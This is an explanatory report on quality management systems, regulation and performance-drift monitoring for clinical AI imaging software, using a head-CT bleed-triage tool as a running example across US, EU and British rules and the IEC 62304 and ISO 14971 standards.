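# Quality management of clinical AI software and monitoring for performance drift in hospitals

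## What a quality system is, what drift is, and who is responsible for what

Clinical AI software uses machine learning to help diagnose or treat patients. Most of it analyses medical images, for example to mark a suspected fracture on an X-ray, measure a lung nodule, or move an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's reading list. Regulators generally treat such software as a medical device, so the manufacturer (the organisation legally responsible for the device) has to build and change it under a quality management system (QMS). A QMS is the set of documented procedures, roles and records that control how a product is designed, changed, released and followed up. The deployer (the hospital or clinic that uses the software on patients) has a different problem, which is that the software can lose accuracy after installation even if nobody has changed its code. The usual cause is drift,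 a change over time in the data the software receives or in how those data relate to disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. In September 2026 the list held 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Radiology's share of new authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025 (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*). These figures count authorisations, so an updated version of an old product can appear as a second entry. The list is also not exhaustive, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

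Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) traced 1,357 devices through trial registers and publications and found that three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

### From an image to a flag

The example throughout is software that flags suspected bleeding inside the skull on a head CT scan so that a radiologist reads that scan sooner.

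A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays. Fresh blood absorbs slightly more than brain and looks brighter. The developer trains a neural network on thousands of past scans that experts have labelled "bleed" or "no bleed", adjusting the network's internal weights until its output tends to be high for scans with bleeding and low for scans without. In the example, the manufacturer then freezes the weights, so the network does the same arithmetic on each new scan. It returns a score, here between 0 and 1, which is not a diagnosis and may not be a well-calibrated probability. The software flags every scan that scores at or above a separate setting, the decision threshold, such as 0.5.

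### The quality system behind the tool

*Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2015), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators, explains in plain terms how a QMS applies to software. It describes a management layer that assigns responsibility and resources, a set of support processes that run all the time (risk management, document control, version control and others), and the steps that take a product from requirements to retirement. The international standard ISO 13485 sets out the same ideas as formal requirements. Each company decides which job titles carry which responsibilities. In the guide's two fictitious firms, the large one makes its chief medical officer responsible for patient safety, while the start-up gives the job to its software development manager.

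For the head-CT tool, a product team might talk to radiologists and emergency doctors, then write requirements that the software flag bleeding on adult head CT and return a result within five minutes. After a risk analysis, the team adds a requirement that the software show an error if part of the scan is missing, because staff could take the lack of an alert to mean there is no bleeding. Testers then check that the software meets each written requirement (verification) and that it does what users need in its intended setting (validation). A named manager reads the test records and signs the release. After that, support staff log every complaint, and nobody changes the model, the threshold or the supporting code until someone with the authority to do so has approved a change request.

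A company needs version records so that it can investigate complaints about earlier versions of its software. If a hospital reports in June that the tool missed a bleed in March, the company has to be able to rebuild the version that was running in March. IMDRF lists recovering past versions as one of the purposes of configuration management, and says that customer complaints may be the major source of quality data for a software company.

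Suppose the investigation finds that one scanner model sends its slices in an unusual order and the software scrambles them. Repairing the faulty version is a correction. Finding out why testing missed the fault, and adding scans from that model to the test set, is corrective action. Looking for the same weakness with other scanners before anyone complains is preventive action. The whole procedure, called corrective and preventive action (CAPA), includes a check that the fix worked. However, IMDRF acknowledges that proof of having followed the processes does not guarantee good software.

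### Measuring accuracy

The counts below are invented for illustration. They describe 1,000 head CT scans, 100 of them from patients who did have a bleed.

| Score | Bleed | No bleed | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| 0.5 to 0.79 | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the tool flags the top two rows, giving 90 true positives (flagged, bleed), 45 false positives (flagged, no bleed), 10 false negatives (missed bleeds) and 855 true negatives. The usual measures are calculated from these four numbers.

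| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of bleeds that the tool flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of bleed-free scans that it leaves alone | 855 / 900 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flags that are right | 90 / 135 | 67% |
| Flag rate | Share of all scans that it flags | 135 / 1,000 | 13.5% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.8, the tool would raise only 79 flags and 70 of them would be right (a PPV of 89%), but it would miss 30 bleeds instead of 10.

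The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The scan with a bleed is in a higher-scoring row in 79,470 of them and in the same row in 9,900, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (79,470 + 4,950) / 90,000, or about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

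The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay the same while the tool gets worse in use. Suppose a scanner upgrade shrank every score by three eighths, so that 0.8 became 0.5. The ranking and the AUC would not change, but the 20 bleeds in the middle row would now fall below the threshold, and sensitivity would drop from 90% to 70%. A similar problem, called calibration drift, occurs in practice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks moved away from the actual rates of injury.

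All the measures except flag rate need a reference standard, the best available answer to whether each patient had a bleed. In its guidance for UK departments, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging when those are unavailable. The radiologist's report is convenient, but it overstates the tool's accuracy when both the radiologist and the software miss a bleed, because the case is counted as a true negative.

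### Why a fixed model can change in performance

A frozen network always returns the same score for the same image. But its sensitivity also depends on the patients, scanners and diagnoses where it is used, so a sensitivity of 90% can change when any of these change.

*Acquisition shift* is a change in how images are made, such as a new scanner, software version or reconstruction method, or a lower dose, so that the same patient would now produce a different image. The standard example is a mammography software upgrade in Grampian, Scotland, after which an unchanged AI tool recalled about three times as many women. On head CT, a new reconstruction setting that made images noisier might similarly raise or lower an AI tool's scores.

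With a *change in patient mix or disease frequency*, the scanner stays the same but the patients differ. During the COVID-19 pandemic, admissions shifted sharply towards sicker patients as people with milder illness stayed away, and this disrupted the models hospitals used to forecast bed occupancy, according to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. For the head-CT tool, suppose the emergency department starts scanning many more people after minor falls, so that 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed instead of 100. If bleeds look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 95%, and the tool finds 18 bleeds and raises 49 false alarms per 1,000 scans. PPV falls from 67% to 27%, and radiologists will reasonably say the tool has got worse. In practice, the new bleeds would probably also be smaller, so sensitivity would fall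 too.

*A change in what counts as disease* changes what a model should detect. Hospitals define sepsis differently, for example, and *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction models trained on one institution's definition performed poorly where staff used modified criteria. Coding changes can also make models less accurate over time. New diagnosis codes arrived with the pandemic, and models trained on the older codes deteriorated from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*. If radiologists began to report traces of old blood that they used to ignore, the head-CT tool's measured sensitivity would fall even though the patients, scanner and software had not changed.

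Statisticians instead classify drift by which probability distribution changes. If *X* is the image and *Y* is whether the patient has the disease, a change in the distribution of images, P(*X*), is covariate drift. A change in disease frequency, P(*Y*), is target drift or label shift, and a change in how disease relates to images, P(*Y*|*X*), is concept drift. These definitions are exact but fit hospital work badly. Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for an expert group at the UK device regulator, put both scanner updates and ageing populations under covariate drift. They put differing sepsis definitions under target drift, whereas the paper with the bed-forecasting example calls them concept drift. Sorting drift by cause is more useful to a hospital, because the remedy depends on the cause.

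A wrong guess about the cause of drift can do harm. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method for realigning a tool's scores after a change in imaging. The method assumes that disease is roughly as common as before, and the paper warns against using it for automatic recalibration when too little is known about the cause. If scores have risen because more patients are bleeding, realigning them would hide real bleeds. Accuracy figures alone cannot identify the cause, because all three statistical types of drift can produce the same pattern of decline, as Rotalinti and colleagues point out.

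A scanner upgrade can degrade a model's performance overnight, but other drift is slower. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained usable for more than a year and then declined gradually.

### Who watches what

In the UK the manufacturer has a legal duty of post-market surveillance: it must collect experience with the device after sale and act on it. Post-deployment monitoring is the hospital's own checking of the tool and of the setting it works in, and the Royal College of Radiologists places responsibility for it with the department. The division follows from what each side can see. The manufacturer hears complaints from every customer and can change the model, but it may not know that one hospital replaced a scanner on Tuesday. The hospital knows that, and it holds the final diagnoses,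 yet it usually cannot open the software. (A hospital that builds its own tool takes on both roles.)

The College gives a hypothetical case involving a head-CT triage tool. A child with bleeding in the skull has a scan during a busy shift. The tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the software will move the scan up the list, and the report comes several hours late. The software stayed within its specification, so a manufacturer looking for malfunctions might have found none. The failure was in the department's arrangements, which put adults and children on one reading list and left staff unaware of the tool's limits. The department then keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head CT to the top of the list. The College also advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the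 supplier of which patients a tool is validated for.

How much responsibility hospitals should bear is disputed. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, argue that monitoring cannot rest solely with individual institutions, and suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable it as a condition of deployment. They have a point, since they also say many radiology tools run with limited means of checking performance, but a vendor's dashboard would not have caught the radiographer's assumption.

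Within the hospital's share, the College distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Evaluation* takes place before or at go-live and checks whether the tool performs as expected. For the head-CT tool, the department might run it for some weeks in shadow mode, on live scans but with the results hidden from clinicians. The figures from that period become the baseline for later comparisons. An *audit* is a periodic, structured review in which someone compares a set of outputs with the reference standard and recalculates sensitivity or PPV. *Monitoring* means routinely tracking indicators that need no confirmed diagnosis, such as flag rate, turnaround time, or how often radiologists disagree with the software.

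Monitoring is quick and takes little work, but its results are ambiguous. If the head-CT tool's flag rate climbed from 13.5% to 20%, the department might be seeing more bleeds, or a new scanner setting might be producing false alarms. An audit of the recent flags would tell the two apart, because PPV should hold or rise if there are more bleeds and would fall if there are more false alarms.

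## Working out which rules apply to a tool

Whether anyone must legally monitor an AI tool after installation depends on the country and sometimes on how the supplier describes the product. Four questions settle most cases: is the software a medical device, who is its manufacturer, where do clinicians use it, and what must the hospital itself do? It helps to ask them in that order because most of the manufacturer's duties apply only if the software is a device, and a hospital that counts as the manufacturer takes on nearly all of them.

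The head-CT tool is a device in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain, and its manufacturer needs a quality system in each. The hospital's duties differ much more. (Northern Ireland follows EU device law, which is why the third jurisdiction is Great Britain and not the UK.)

### Is the software a medical device?

Which rules apply to a tool depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer claims it is for in the labelling, instructions and advertising. Whether it uses machine learning doesn't matter at this stage. A neural network that predicts missed appointments is not a medical device, but a simple formula that calculates a drug dose may well be one.

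US law starts from a broad definition and then takes things out. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the functions that Congress excluded in the 21st Century Cures Act: administrative support for a health facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and the transfer, storage or display of certain data. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. The FDA updated its guidance on that exclusion on 6 January 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a law firm's summary, the software has to meet four conditions:

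- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

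The head-CT tool analyses images, so it is a device even if its supplier stresses that a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The definition of a device might not cover a program that reads the notes of a patient with long-standing headaches and suggests whether to order a scan, showing the guideline behind its advice. Since the 2026 update, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers only one clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other conditions. This enforcement policy does not cover tools that read scans, and the FDA can change it.

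EU and British law also define a device by its medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Neither has an exclusion for decision support like the American one, so the headache program could be a device in the EU and Britain but not in the United States.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. If a supplier offers a US hospital software that drafts reports directly from scans, the hospital should ask which authorisation covers that function.

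### Who is the manufacturer?

For a tool on the market, the manufacturer is the organisation that sells it under its own name, which may not be the company that invoices the hospital. Hospitals often buy imaging AI through a platform that carries products from several developers, and the platform company may be only a distributor. The label and instructions for use name the legally responsible organisation. If that organisation is based abroad, all three jurisdictions require it to appoint a local representative.

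A hospital can become the manufacturer without meaning to. Under EU device law, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar rule for deployers who substantially modify a high-risk system or put their own name on it. Moving the head-CT tool's threshold within a range that the instructions allow should be safe. Retraining the network on the hospital's own scans probably is not. (EU law partly exempts software that a hospital builds for its own use.)

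### United States: a quality system for the maker, little for the hospital

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, so a manufacturer can use largely the same quality system for American and European regulators. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the rules now specifically require risk management, and US statute prevails where it conflicts with the standard.

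The QMSR applies to manufacturers of finished devices who intend to distribute them commercially. It covers the company that makes the head-CT tool but not a hospital that only uses it, so it does not require the hospital to record a baseline or audit the tool's flags. The FDA exempts certain device types from most quality-system requirements, but their manufacturers must still keep complaint files.

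Most AI devices are in Class II (moderate risk) and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, exempting several types of AI radiology device from this step had been under consideration. An exemption would end the review before sale but would not by itself remove the quality-system rules or the duty to report adverse events.

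The QMSR does not specify how a manufacturer should watch for drift. The FDA proposed an approach in January 2025, in draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their life cycle. Yoo and Bailey explain in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the agency wants manufacturers to look actively for changes in a device's performance, its inputs and the context in which people use it. The draft suggests including a monitoring plan in the quality system. The plan would describe how the manufacturer detects and assesses changes in performance, looks for causes such as new patient groups or altered input data, and delivers updates and other fixes.

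The manufacturer of the head-CT tool might collect monthly flag rates from its customers, compare them by scanner model and software version, and decide in advance how large a change would prompt a warning to hospitals. The FDA uses "data drift" for changes in the systems that produce a device's inputs, which is close to acquisition shift. It recognises that users may not notice the effect. A manufacturer can also include its monitoring plan as a risk control in its application for authorisation. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer has a clearer basis for handling later changes, particularly if it also has a predetermined change control plan.

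The draft is not binding, and FDA guidance creates no legal duties even when final. The document was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers should check the FDA's website before they rely on the draft wording.

In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December. It asked which metrics and time frames people use, where their data come from, what should trigger a further assessment, how clinicians' behaviour affects results, and what obstacles and incentives exist. These basic questions suggest that the agency did not yet have a monitoring method it was ready to require.

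The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress told the FDA to assess, within 90 days of the passage of its 2026 funding, whether it needs new authority to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. Some stakeholders want the agency to have new powers, and others consider its existing ones adequate. A hospital that uses a tool as sold has few duties under federal device law beyond reporting deaths and serious injuries, and a US hospital that tracks its head-CT tool's accuracy does so largely by choice or under a contract.

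### European Union: two laws for one device

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to run a QMS. Articles 83 to 86 require it to collect and analyse data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, with a written plan and regular reports. The MDR also puts most diagnostic software above the lowest risk class, so the head-CT tool needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess devices.

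The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if listed EU product laws cover it as a product, or as a safety component of one, and require a third party to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices qualify as high-risk, except the few that manufacturers may certify themselves.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept medical devices under both laws but postponed the high-risk rules for them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist users or make a service more efficient. This exclusion probably would not help a supplier who argues that reordering a reading list only improves efficiency, because the head-CT software is itself the device and not a component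 of one.

Three articles of the AI Act matter most for quality management and monitoring. Article 17 requires the provider (the Act's term for the manufacturer) to have a QMS that covers design control, testing, data management and monitoring, among other things. A device manufacturer can add these to the system it already runs. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The amendment dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. (Article 72 is outside the chapter that legislators postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are inside it. In practice the duty should therefore start with the others.)

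Article 26 gives hospitals duties of their own. As a deployer, a hospital will have to:

- use the tool according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that the input data it controls are suitable for the tool's intended purpose;
- monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions, tell the provider about problems, and suspend use if the tool may present a risk;
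- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

For the head-CT tool, the duty on input data would include keeping children's scans out of software validated only for adults. It arguably also includes checking that a new reconstruction setting is within the range the supplier tested. The monitoring duty is only as specific as the instructions, so before signing a contract, a hospital should ask the supplier which indicators to follow and how large a change should cause concern.

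In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) turn these duties into a ten-step plan for healthcare facilities. They cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act, and note that breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Their plan is useful, but it appeared in June and assumes an August 2026 deadline, which the amendment has since changed.

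Under Article 4, as amended, providers and deployers, including hospitals, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The head-CT tool might also fall under Annex III of the Act, which lists other high-risk uses, including emergency healthcare patient triage, because it moves suspected bleeds up a reading list. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start earlier, on 2 December 2027. A public hospital might also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the tool. Article 27 applies this requirement to Annex III systems but not to AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although Dennstädt and colleagues describe the assessment as mandatory for high-risk clinical AI in general. If a tool falls into both groups, its provider follows the device-law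 procedure for approval, but it is less clear which start date applies. Hospitals should ask the manufacturer to state the tool's classification in writing.

Tools already on the market have a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that if a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules unless it significantly changes the design after that date. A manufacturer might therefore put off retraining a model that has drifted in order to avoid a new assessment. The original Act also set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so public hospitals should check whether it covers them.

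### The argument over double regulation

MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, wanted medical AI to be regulated only through device law. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the MDR already sets strict requirements for safety and performance, and that a second layer of rules adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new technology without raising standards. It has a point about surveillance, since the MDR and Article 72 of the AI Act both require, in very similar words, active and systematic collection of performance data throughout a product's life.

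The argument for keeping both laws is that AI brings specific risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. In the amendment, the European Union presents the AI Act as a complement to device law and says manufacturers can add the extra requirements to their existing risk and quality systems. To reduce overlap, the amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements can be limited because device law gives at least equal protection. This power covers the QMS rules in Article 17, but not hospitals' duties in Article 26 or manufacturers' AI monitoring in Article 72.

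Machinery makers got the kind of arrangement that MedTech Europe wanted. The Commission has to write the main AI requirements into machinery law, including those on quality management and post-market monitoring, so manufacturers will still face most of them. But it does not have to carry over Article 26, which contains the hospital's monitoring duty. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, hospitals could lose that duty, because the MDR places few obligations on a hospital that only uses a device. This would harm drift detection more than any change to the manufacturer's paperwork, since the hospital is usually the first to know about a new scanner or protocol.

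A separate reform of the MDR, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, has reopened the question. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) writes in *Medical devices* that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current framework. Taylor Wessing expects the proposal, if adopted, to make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act only a limited role.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such assessments. The vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) still have to agree on a text. Manufacturers would be unwise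 to plan on an exemption before then.

### Great Britain: device law plus NHS safety standards

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The head-CT tool comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The device's risk class determines the quality-system checks required before sale, and the older British classification rules can put software in a lower class than the EU MDR does.

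The rules that apply after a device is sold are newer. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1368) came into force on 16 June 2025. They require a manufacturer to run a surveillance system under a written plan, look for trends in the data it collects, and act on what it finds. The duties apply whether the device carries the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark, but they do not apply to a hospital that only uses it.

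The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 do apply to the hospital. They require the employer responsible for a radiology service to keep an up-to-date equipment inventory, which has had to include software since amendments in October 2024. A CT department should therefore list the head-CT tool. The regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation, but it makes sense to keep one list for all imaging AI. If the list also records each tool's software version and the scanners that feed it, staff can quickly see which tools a scanner upgrade might affect.

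In England, two NHS clinical-safety standards for health IT add duties. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. Both require a clinical safety officer (a suitably qualified clinician), a hazard log, and a safety case that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. They can apply to software that is not a medical device, so an English hospital still needs to check them when a tool falls outside the device rules.

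In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case, a radiographer wrongly assumed that the head-CT tool would prioritise a child's scan. A hospital working to DCB0160 should look for that kind of hazard before the tool goes live, record what it will do about it, and revisit the safety case when the tool or the workflow changes. The standard does not set a minimum sensitivity or a number of scans to audit, so hospitals have to get that detail from professional guidance such as the College's, which is not law.

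### Duties by party and jurisdiction

The table describes the rules as of early December 2026 for a hospital that uses the head-CT tool as supplied. The EU dates apply if the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

| Party and task | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: quality system | QMSR, since 2 February 2026 | MDR Article 10, now; AI Act Article 17, from 2 August 2028 | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with checks that depend on risk class; DCB0129 in England |
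| Manufacturer: follow-up after sale | Complaint files and adverse-event reports, now; an AI monitoring plan only as a recommendation in draft guidance | MDR Articles 83–86, now; AI Act Article 72, in practice from 2 August 2028 | SI 2024/1368, since 16 June 2025 |
| Hospital: monitoring and safety | No general duty to monitor accuracy under federal device law; must report deaths and serious injuries | AI Act Article 26, from 2 August 2028 | DCB0160 in England |
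| Hospital: records and staff | No AI-specific duty under federal device law | Support for AI literacy, now; logs for at least six months, from 2 August 2028 | Equipment inventory that includes software, for imaging with ionising radiation; hazard log and safety case in England |

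## Building and maintaining software under ISO 13485, IEC 62304 and ISO 14971

A manufacturer usually builds the quality system for medical AI software from three international standards. ISO 13485 covers the organisation, IEC 62304 the software life cycle, and ISO 14971 the risks. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to have a quality system and to manage risk under ISO 14971. The more harm the software could cause, the more thoroughly the team must design and test it. US law now incorporates ISO 13485. Elsewhere the standards are mostly voluntary, but following them is the usual way to show compliance.

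| Standard | What the manufacturer has to do | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Assign responsibilities, train staff, control documents and suppliers, review designs, handle complaints | Device file, design file, audit and complaint records |
| IEC 62304 | Plan, specify, design, test, release and maintain the software | Development plan, requirements, architecture, test reports, version history, problem reports |
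| ISO 14971 | Work out how the device could cause harm, reduce each risk, keep checking after sale | Risk management file |

ISO 13485 covers more of AI development than its general wording suggests. If the maker of the head-CT tool pays outside radiologists to label its training scans, those radiologists are suppliers, so the company has to set criteria for choosing them, give them written instructions and check their work. The standard also requires a company to validate the software it uses in its quality system and production, which probably includes the labelling program and the scripts that train the network.

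ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 (2026), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, recommends that the team assessing risk include people who understand model development, IT, algorithm testing, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. A team of data scientists alone might not know that a busy radiographer could take a missing alert as reassurance.

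IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of a medical device, even when the device consists entirely of software (International Electrotechnical Commission, *Medical device software*, 2006). A manufacturer could therefore follow every clause and be certified without showing that the head-CT tool gets bleeds read sooner. That evidence belongs to design validation under ISO 13485.

### Safety classes and the assumption of failure

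IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, summarises them by the worst possible harm: no injury in class A, non-serious injury in class B, and death or serious injury in class C. These classes are separate from regulators' device classes, so an FDA Class II device can contain class C software.

To set the software's safety class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, and considers what could happen next. This is because a programming fault appears every time the right input triggers it, rather than at random like the failure of a worn part, and nobody can say how many faults remain undiscovered. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that manufacturers tend to overlook that this rule applies only to setting the class. Later risk estimates do not all have to assume failure.

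The 2015 amendment lets the manufacturer consider safeguards outside the software before it assigns the safety class. For the head-CT tool, the obvious safeguard is that a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Class C is still the safer choice, because delay in treating a bleed can kill and staff may rely on the tool, as the radiographer did in the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case. If they do, a supplier can't justify a lower class by arguing that a missed bleed leaves the patient no worse off than without the tool.

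IEC 62304 requires a plan, requirements, system tests, version control and a way to handle problems for software in every class. Class B adds an architecture, integration testing and checks on individual units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. A manufacturer can give part of the product a lower class if it can show that a failure in that part cannot affect the rest. A module that counts how many scans the head-CT tool processes each month might qualify, but the tool's neural network would not.

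### IEC 62304 from plan to problem report

The work starts with a development plan, which sets out the tasks, deliverables and tools, and how the team will trace each requirement to a test. The Johner Institute objects that the standard puts this plan before the requirements and architecture, even though a team can hardly choose its tools until it knows what it is building. Teams may work in repeated cycles, so they can address this by updating the plan as they go.

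The software requirements come next. For the head-CT tool, they cover the scans it accepts, the results it returns, its speed, its security, its connection to the reading list, and every safeguard from the risk analysis that the software must provide. Each requirement needs an identifier and wording that a tester can check. The Johner Institute criticises the standard's chapter on requirements for mixing users' needs, software requirements and design decisions. It reports that even some large corporations write two versions of their requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. This is a bad sign, because the auditor then checks a document that nobody used to build the product.

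The architecture divides the software into parts and defines how they connect. The head-CT tool might have separate parts that receive scans, check them, prepare the images, run the network, apply the threshold and update the reading list. Developers then write and test the smallest parts, called units in the standard. Integration testing checks that the parts work together, and system testing checks the whole program against its requirements. The records should show the version tested, who tested it, and the expected and actual results.

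Before release, the team confirms that testing is complete, lists known faults and judges whether each is acceptable. It archives the released version and, for classes B and C, records how it created that version. For an AI tool, this record should include the data, code, settings and computing environment used in the training run that produced the weights.

Maintenance begins at release and follows its own plan. Staff collect feedback, decide which reports describe a real problem, assess the effect on safety, and approve or refuse each change. An approved change goes back through the relevant development steps. The amendment provides a separate route for software that a company built before it followed the standard. The company reviews the existing evidence and closes the important gaps.

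Configuration management and problem resolution run throughout. In configuration management, the team gives every part a version, allows changes only after approval, and keeps a retrievable history. In problem resolution, it writes up each problem, investigates the cause, informs the people affected, looks for trends and checks that the fix worked. Maintenance and problem resolution both impose rules on problem reports, and according to the Johner Institute, many manufacturers do not understand why. Roughly, maintenance covers deciding what to do about a product in use, while problem resolution is the method of investigation, which the team also needs during development.

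### Machine-learning libraries and other third-party software

Hardly any AI company writes all its own code. The head-CT tool might use one open-source library to read the image files, another to resize the images and a third to run the network. IEC 62304 calls such components SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers software not developed for use in a medical device and older software without adequate development records.

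The manufacturer has to record each component's name, supplier and exact version. For classes B and C, it must also state what the component has to do, what hardware and software it needs, and whether any fault on the supplier's published list could endanger a patient. Checking these faults is a lot of work for a popular machine-learning library, which may have thousands of open issues. The manufacturer can narrow the search to the functions its product calls, provided it records how it did so.

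Library updates need the same care. Suppose a new version of the resizing library blends neighbouring pixels slightly differently. The program still runs and every unit test passes, but the network now receives smoother images than it was trained on, and some scores near the threshold cross it. The manufacturer should keep a fixed set of scans, run them before and after each update, and compare the scores.

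Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on other images, then adjust it with medical scans. IEC 62304, published in 2006, does not directly address whether these pretrained weights are software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Treating them as SOUP is sensible, since the manufacturer did not create them and may know little about the data used to train them.

### One hazard from end to end

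In this example, which uses invented figures, the head-CT tool classifies a scan with an unsupported slice thickness as normal. The manufacturer trained and tested the tool on slices between 0.5 and 2.5 mm thick. Scanners often produce both thin-slice and thick-slice image sets of the same head, and a hospital's routing rule sometimes sends the tool the 5 mm set by mistake.

A CT slice averages everything within its thickness. A flat layer of blood 1 mm deep can fill a 1 mm slice, but it occupies only a fifth of a 5 mm slice, so it stands out from the brain only a fifth as much. The network returns a low score, the software raises no flag, and the scan waits in the routine queue while staff assume the tool has checked it. The possible harm is death or disability from late treatment.

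To estimate the risk, the team considers 10,000 scans. Fifty arrive with slices that are too thick, and five of those show a bleed. In tests on thick slices, sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, so the tool would miss two of the five. If one missed bleed in ten leads to serious harm, that is 0.2 serious harms per 10,000 scans, or one in 50,000. ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to set its own limit for acceptable risk. This manufacturer's limit for serious harm is one in a million scans, so it has to reduce the risk.

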